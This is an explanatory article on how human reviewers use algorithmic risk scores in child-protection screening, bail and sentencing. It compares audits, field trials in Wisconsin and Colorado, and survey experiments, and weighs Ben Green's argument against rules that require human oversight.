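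The draft disclosed that two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had built the tool under contract and still worked with the county. They had an interest in a favourable result, although the county did not commission the study. Its central finding has some outside support. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, whom the county hired as independent evaluators, also found that the racial gap in investigations shrank, according to the county's summary.

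In their audit of the tool's design, the ACLU and HRDAG applied a 2021 version of the model to records from 2010 to 2014. They found that the current rule would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. The two groups' results were much closer when each child was scored separately, so much of the disparity came from judging a household by its highest-scoring child.

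The auditors also criticised inputs that a family can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. Someone had been in 65 per cent of the Black households and 40 per cent of the others. When the auditors retrained the model without any such inputs, its AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737.

But removing those inputs would not have closed the gap. Among reports involving five or more people, the difference between the shares of Black and other households recommended for investigation would have fallen from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The audit makes a good case that the county could drop the permanent marks with little downside, but a weaker case that those marks are the main source of the disparity.

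### Why the studies reach different judgments

| Study | What it compares | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues | The formula alone, with screeners using it | 20 points against 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners before the tool, with screeners using it | 11 points against about 8 |
| ACLU | High-risk labels for Black households, with those for others | 33% against 20% |

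All three results can be true. Screeners' decisions showed a racial gap before the tool was introduced, the formula alone would have produced a larger one, and screeners using the formula produced a smaller gap than either. The figures come from different years and use different definitions, so the differences between the rows are approximate.

Each comparison is relevant to a different decision. If the county were considering abolishing the tool, the relevant alternative would be the old way of screening, and Rittenhouse's study would support keeping the tool. If the county wanted to take away screeners' power to override the score, Cheng's study would be a strong warning against doing so. The audit shows that the county could also choose a different tool, an option that neither of the other studies covers.

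A more basic disagreement is over how large the gap should be. Some of it could reflect real differences in danger to children, since poverty is linked to maltreatment and is more common among Black families. But Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that before the tool was introduced, Black children were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to be investigated than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If that is right, most of the original gap was unwarranted.

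They also found that both groups had fewer needless investigations and fewer missed children after the tool's introduction. But they judged whether a decision was a mistake by whether a removal followed. The ACLU auditors object to this kind of test because removal is a decision by the child-protection system, and the tool influences whom that system examines. A child whom nobody visits is less likely to be removed, regardless of conditions at home.

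### What a family can find out or challenge

Parents in Allegheny County cannot see their score, and neither can their lawyers or the investigator who visits them, according to the Associated Press investigation *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* (Ho and Burke, 2023). The county says that hiding the score from investigators keeps it from affecting later decisions, such as whether to remove a child. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias. Hiding the score from parents is harder to justify, although a lawyer who had it might bring it into court, where it could influence the judge.

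Families can contest a child's removal in court, but they have no obvious way to contest the decision to investigate them. Even if parents could see their score, they couldn't change many of the inputs, because those are past events.

Parents may learn little about their score, as the case of Lauren and Andrew Hackney shows. In 2021 the county took their seven-month-old daughter into custody after they brought her to hospital with dehydration, and two years later she had still not come home. Lauren Hackney has an attention disorder that can affect her memory, and her husband has lasting damage from a stroke. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (2023). The county, however, says caseworkers never see the score. No public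 evidence establishes what the Hackneys' score was or whether it contributed to the removal.

Frank complained to the civil rights division of the US Justice Department that the tool discriminated against disabled parents by using mental health records and similar data. The auditors found some support for this when they compared people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history of mental health or addiction treatment in the county's database. Those with the history scored up to three points higher, which can be enough to raise a 17 to the level where an investigation is mandatory. Parents who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in the database.

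Press coverage helped prompt the complaint. In April 2022, the Associated Press reported on possible racial bias in the tool. Two anonymous sources told Ho and Burke that Justice Department lawyers later cited the AP's reporting when they urged people to submit formal complaints. Oregon dropped a similar tool within months of the first report, but Allegheny County kept its own.

Frank says the department opened an official investigation in February 2023, but the department would not comment. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a self-published investigative article that is highly critical of such tools, reports that the department had published no findings by July 2026. It also reports that the federal health department was by then offering child-welfare agencies grants to try out predictive tools of their own.

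The county has sometimes removed disability-related data from the model, but apparently not as a lasting response to criticism. The audit found that the second version lacked some benefits data because the data format had changed, and that the third version again included mental health diagnoses.

### The county's case for keeping the tool

The county says that mental health records help to predict removals and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. It also says that screeners have to make more than 80 decisions a day and can't read every record properly. According to the county, before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk families and failed to investigate a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But these risk categories come from the tool itself, so the comparison assumes that the tool was right and the screeners were wrong.

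In its 2024 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that the tool had improved decisions and reduced racial disparities, and that many of the critics' fears did not appear justified. Relying partly on the 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the department reported that the racial gap in removals had fallen by 73 per cent. The draft counted removals only among families the county had investigated. The published study counts them among all reported families and finds a smaller but still substantial reduction of 48 per cent.

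Allegheny County still uses the tool. In October 2026 the county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the tool as a support for professional judgment and mentioned no plan to withdraw it.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score when they set bail. It also made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, unless the judge had a reason to do otherwise.

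Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than one million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges sharply altered the kind of bail they set, but the number of people released rose only a little. The effect then faded as judges returned to their old habits. More defendants missed court dates or committed crimes before trial. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across the state's regions.

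In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied bail decisions under the same law and found that racial disparities grew. According to Cheng and Chouldechova's summary of the study, judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population were also more willing to follow the default.

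The difference between counties would widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in one county release 60 per cent of defendants without money bail, and judges in another release 40 per cent:

| | White defendants | Released | Black defendants | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A (60%) | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| County B (40%) | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
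| Both | 100 | 56 | 100 | 44 |

The gap in this invented example is 12 points, although neither county has a gap of its own. Such differences may partly explain why Albright and Stevenson reached different conclusions. Stevenson's adjustment for regional trends would remove some of them, while Albright counted them as part of the law's effect. The two also measured different things, since a defendant can still go home by paying the money bail a judge sets.

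According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers largely agreed by 2020 that risk scores had disappointed in bail courts because judges varied so much in how closely they followed them. But getting judges to follow the scores more closely would help only if the scores led to better decisions than judges made without them.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for certain felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2021), by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, compared sentences before and after the change. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences than before, and those with low scores received shorter ones. Reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the study found no evidence of an effect on racial disparities.

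Judges often overrode the high scores of young people by giving them lenient sentences. Young people tended to score high because they are more likely to reoffend than older people. Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency with a long tradition of treating young people as less blameworthy.

Judges may overrule a score for reasons other than preventing crime, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may not be one. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust. Allegheny's screeners also have reasons unrelated to predicting a removal. For example, they might leave a high-scoring family alone because an investigator visited it the week before.

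Researchers could detect the leniency towards young defendants because it recurred across many sentences, but they could not tell why a particular young man received a short one. The judge may have considered his age, been impressed by an apology, or misread the score. The data contain only the score, the sentence and some facts about the case, which would be the same under all three explanations.

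### The missing outcomes of people in jail

To find out whether an override was a good decision, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. In bail cases this is often unknown, because the researcher cannot see whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released.

In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants with a formula's recommendations. She releases 70, of whom 13 offend before trial:

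| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Formula recommends release | 60 people, 9 offend | 20 people, unknown |
| Formula recommends detention | 10 people, 4 offend | 10 people, unknown |

She has overridden the formula 30 times, in both directions. The outcomes of the 10 people she released against its advice are known, but those of the 20 she detained against its advice are not. Following the formula would have meant releasing 80 people, including those 20. Whether that would have been safer depends on how many of the 20 would have offended:

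judge: 13 / 70 = 18.6 per cent of those released

formula, if 3 of the 20 would have offended: 12 / 80 = 15 per cent

formula, if 10 of the 20 would have offended: 19 / 80 = 23.8 per cent

The first of the two formula results assumes that the 20 would have behaved like the 60 similar people she released. She may have detained them for a good reason that the formula could not take into account, such as a threat made in court. If so, the second result could be closer to the truth.

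Researchers can get around part of this problem when a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges are more lenient. Suppose a colleague of this judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 21 of them offend:

extra people released: 90 − 70 = 20

extra people who offend: 21 − 13 = 8, or 40 per cent

The lenient judge's cases suggest how people like those detained by the stricter judge would have behaved. This works only if the lenient judge would also have released everyone the stricter judge released. The result is also a group average, so it can't identify which of the detained defendants would have offended.

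Child protection has a similar problem. If the county doesn't investigate a family, harm to the child may remain undiscovered. If it does, the investigation may change how the parents behave, and nobody will know what would have happened without it.

### Which judges improve on the formula

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), used differences between bail judges to assess their overrides. They asked whether each judge did better or worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. Keeping the release rate equal made the comparison fair, because either could reduce crime before trial by detaining more people.

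The study found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were fairer. They seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

This result is much more discouraging than the one from Allegheny County, but the two studies tested different abilities. The Allegheny screeners had the correct records in front of them when they compensated for scores that a software fault had made wrong. The judges were overriding an algorithm that was presumably working as intended. To improve on it, they needed useful information that the algorithm lacked, and they had to give that information the right weight.

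Most of these judges were therefore making harmful overrides. Abolishing the power to override would have prevented those mistakes, but it would also have lost the better decisions of the best judges and left nobody to intervene if the software failed, as it did in Pittsburgh. A court could instead use its own records to learn which judges' overrides tend to help, and study how those judges decide. It would need many cases for each judge, because even a good judge will sometimes release a person who goes on to offend.

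## Experiments on whether human review improves decisions

Court files and agency statistics rarely show whether a risk score changed an official's decision, or whether the change did any good. Researchers can test both with an experiment in which they randomly choose which cases come with a score, so that the two groups of cases otherwise differ only by chance.

Researchers have run trials on bail decisions in Wisconsin and on reports of child abuse and neglect in Colorado. Both trials tested whether people decide better with a score than without one. Neither included cases that software decided alone, which the law ruled out in Colorado. The researchers therefore had to estimate whether the score works better with a person reviewing it than on its own, and that estimate required more assumptions.

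### Bail hearings in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment at the first hearing after an arrest. At this hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to come back to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court staff calculated the score for every case but printed it for the judge only if the case number was even.

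The score uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex. It rates the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of committing a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore. The judge also has information that the formulas don't use, such as a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes details of the defendant's job and family.

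Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of the trial. The 2024 preprint of their paper gives these results:

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decided as the formula recommended | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

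When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the decision still matched it in 70 per cent of cases, so seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. This comparison is impossible for the Dutch probation officers because no one withheld OxRec's score in half their cases.

When the score was visible, the judge departed from it less often in both directions. The two changes cancelled out, so 705 people in each group got a signature bond. The score probably matters most when the judge is undecided. At one hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, a prosecutor asked for $300 bail for a man with three pending cases. The court official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

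### Counting the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake here: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Unnecessary cash bail raises the problem of missing outcomes again, but it can be rewritten:

unnecessary cash bail = (everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond) − (those who got a signature bond and did stay out of trouble)

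Random assignment makes the first term about the same in both groups, so it disappears when one group's mistakes are subtracted from the other's. Only visible outcomes remain. The counts published by Imai and colleagues give:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

change in mistakes = (21.3 − 22.4) − (53.1 − 52.4) = −1.8 percentage points

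In a trial of this size, chance could easily produce such a difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant improvement.

They then estimated what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. Their estimate is a range, but throughout that range the formula would have imposed unnecessary cash bail considerably more often than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly better for anyone who considers an unnecessary bail demand at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better.

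The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also too harsh. The test was limited because the model didn't have the police account or the lawyers' arguments. No judge saw its answers, so the result doesn't show how well officials review a language model's output, such as the summaries British asylum caseworkers now receive.

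### Why better information made no difference

Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, in January 2024. They found that the score modestly changed decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the score was available and 58 per cent when it wasn't. But 28 per cent of all defendants in the score group committed a new crime, against 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

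They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score predicted poorly, since defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that cash bail rarely changed how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whichever the judge chose.

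Suppose the score leads a judge to demand cash from an extra 13 of 100 high-risk defendants, as in the group rated 5. If 5 per cent of them respond to bail:

13 × 0.05 = 0.65 people whose behaviour changes

The trial was very unlikely to detect such a small effect. If the second explanation is right, the disappointing outcome is weak evidence against the judges' use of the score, because even excellent decisions would have prevented little crime.

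The county expanded its use of the score before these results were available. A county manager's memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody. The final report followed four years later.

### The child-protection trial in Colorado

The results from Colorado are more encouraging. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills tested a score built by colleagues of Rhema Vaithianathan and Vaithianathan herself, who co-developed Allegheny County's tool. The score predicts the same outcome as Allegheny's, on the same scale.

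The trial ran in one large county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each household to have its score available or not, and the household kept that status if it was reported again. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning. They read each new report aloud, looked up the score if it was available, and discussed the family until they agreed on whether to investigate. They could ignore the score or not look at it, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

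Grimon and Mills measured harm to the children through hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool used. The control group had about 17 injury-related admissions per 100 children and the score group about 13, or 21 per cent fewer. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group, and a difference at least that large would turn up by chance just under 5 times in 100.

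This result is promising but not conclusive. The researchers named the six measures in advance but not how they would combine them, and a simpler count of visits gives a weaker result (10 in 100). They found no clear drop in repeat hotline reports or in removals, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

### How the teams used the score

With the score, the teams did not investigate more families overall or, more surprisingly, more of the families with high scores. An auditor who judged them by how often they followed the tool might have concluded that they were ignoring it.

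But teams that saw a score chose different families to investigate. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6 per cent when it had none. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen a score also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

Grimon and Mills think the score let teams pay more attention to the new allegation because it summarized the family's past contact with the agency, which workers otherwise had to piece together from old records. The discussion notes offer some support. Teams with the score wrote a little more often about siblings, custody and changes over time, and the benefits were concentrated in cases where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or had long discussions. But this explanation was fitted to the results, and a trial that varied what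 the teams saw would test it better.

The findings on race are less certain. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar risk. With it, the rates were about the same. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills also corrected earlier drafts, which had reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups because of a mistake in the statistical programming. The estimated reduction is still large, but it could be due to chance.

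Grimon and Mills compared the teams with a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions favourable to the rule. The teams with the score still did better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families without a visible gain in safety. The researchers conclude that people and the algorithm together do better than either alone. The trial gives good evidence that the score helped the teams, but only suggestive evidence that the teams did better than the score alone would have.

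### Survey experiments with volunteers and officials

Researchers can control exactly what each participant sees in a survey or online experiment. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) used this control in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* to study automation bias and what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

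Selective adherence can lead to unfair outcomes even when the score is fair. Suppose software flags ten claimants with a migration background and ten without, and all twenty cases are equally suspicious. A reviewer who dismisses one flag in the first group and four in the second will investigate nine people from the first group and six from the second. These overrides are harmful, though each may look reasonable when its file is read alone.

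In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. But this comparison would not detect people who trusted both sources too much. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

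The stereotype effect did not appear in the third experiment, which tested more than 1,300 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had not tested a comparable group of civil servants before the scandal. The officials may also have guessed which answers would look bad. If the researchers are right, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

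Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) paid online workers to predict how risky criminal defendants were, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score were still less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to give higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

These volunteers resemble officials in some ways, since a probation officer also seldom learns whether a prediction came true. But the volunteers had short descriptions of strangers and little information that the score lacked, so they had almost no basis for correcting it. A Colorado team had the caller's report, experience of similar families and colleagues who might object. Grimon and Mills doubt that online experiments carry over to complex decisions like the ones they studied, and this difference in information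 is a good reason to. The experiments are better evidence about reviewers who see only a short file and a score, as reviewers in some real offices do.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Green later made a broader argument about laws that require a person to oversee government algorithms. The AI Act's duty of human oversight is a recent example. His argument, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), goes roughly like this:

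1. Oversight rules assume that people can detect and correct an algorithm's errors.
2. The evidence suggests that they often cannot.
3. So the rules do not reliably prevent harm.
4. The rules nevertheless reassure the public and lawmakers, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results.
5. An agency should therefore have to show that its form of oversight works before it relies on it.

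Allegheny County's screeners compensated for many of the faulty scores they saw, and the Colorado teams made good use of a score without treating it as binding. These cases count against Green's stronger statement that human oversight "cannot" address concerns about inaccurate and unfair algorithms. They don't refute the weaker claim that people often fail at oversight. That claim is enough to support his conclusion, because an oversight rule applies to badly run offices as well as good ones.

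Whether human review improves decisions may depend on the conditions of the review. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of many experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if caseworkers are right 70 per cent of the time and software 80 per cent, a typical combination might be right 75 per cent of the time. Results varied a good deal, and Grimon and Mills point to research suggesting that people add more when they have information the software lacks and know that they have it. The Colorado agency kept the new allegation out of the score partly for that reason.

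Feedback may also help. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people who learn the right answer after each case get better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's. An agency could give such feedback where outcomes become known, for example by telling caseworkers when a tribunal cancels a debt they had confirmed. This is harder in bail or child protection, where the decision itself makes some outcomes impossible to observe.

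Workload probably matters too. About a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, with several people in the room. Allegheny's screeners have far less time for each family. A score that helped the Colorado teams may not help one tired person with a queue of cases.

Accepting this reply means accepting much of what Green wants. If review works only under certain conditions, an agency that relies on it ought to show that it has created them. A law that merely requires a person to be present does not make the agency show this.

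His fourth premise is harder to assess because the trials did not study how oversight rules affect politicians or regulators. The Dutch benefits affair is one example in his favour, since an employee's uninformed check was enough to keep the tax office's risk model outside the rule on solely automated decisions. But a duty of oversight can also give an inspector something to enforce, such as access to records of how often staff override the software.

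Another objection to his conclusion is that proving better outcomes can take years. The Dane County evaluation took more than six years from the first hearing to the final report. An agency waiting for such proof would meanwhile rely on unaided officials, who may be just as inaccurate and have not been tested either. A less demanding rule would require agencies to test reviewers with planted errors, as the Home Office could do with its asylum summaries. Such a test could take weeks, but it would not show whether reviewers still spot mistakes after six months in the job.

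### What the trials leave out

Random assignment convincingly shows cause and effect in the office where the trial took place. The Wisconsin and Colorado trials had real caseloads and managers, but these were the same for cases with and without a score, so the trials can't show how review would change under heavier pressure. Colorado's managers encouraged workers to consult the score and trained them not to decide on it alone. Managers in other agencies have wanted particular results, as when US immigration officers almost stopped releasing detainees whom their own software rated low risk.

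Fear of blame is also hard to study with online volunteers, who won't be blamed publicly for a bad decision. A judge who releases a defendant against a formula's advice may be blamed in the newspapers if the defendant hurts someone, whereas a judge who followed the formula has an excuse. The Dane County judge faced this risk in every hearing, but the experiment did not measure how much it influenced decisions.

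The field trials also used scores that were meant to be correct, so the best evidence on how experienced staff respond to broken software still comes from accidents like the one in Allegheny County. Because the same people handled cases with and without scores, they may have applied what they learned from the tool to both groups of cases, which would make its effect look smaller. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign of this but could not rule it out.

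Agencies could learn more by randomly varying the conditions of review as well as the score. They could vary how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, whether reviewers see the inputs behind a score, or whether they must give a written reason for accepting a recommendation, as they often must for rejecting one.
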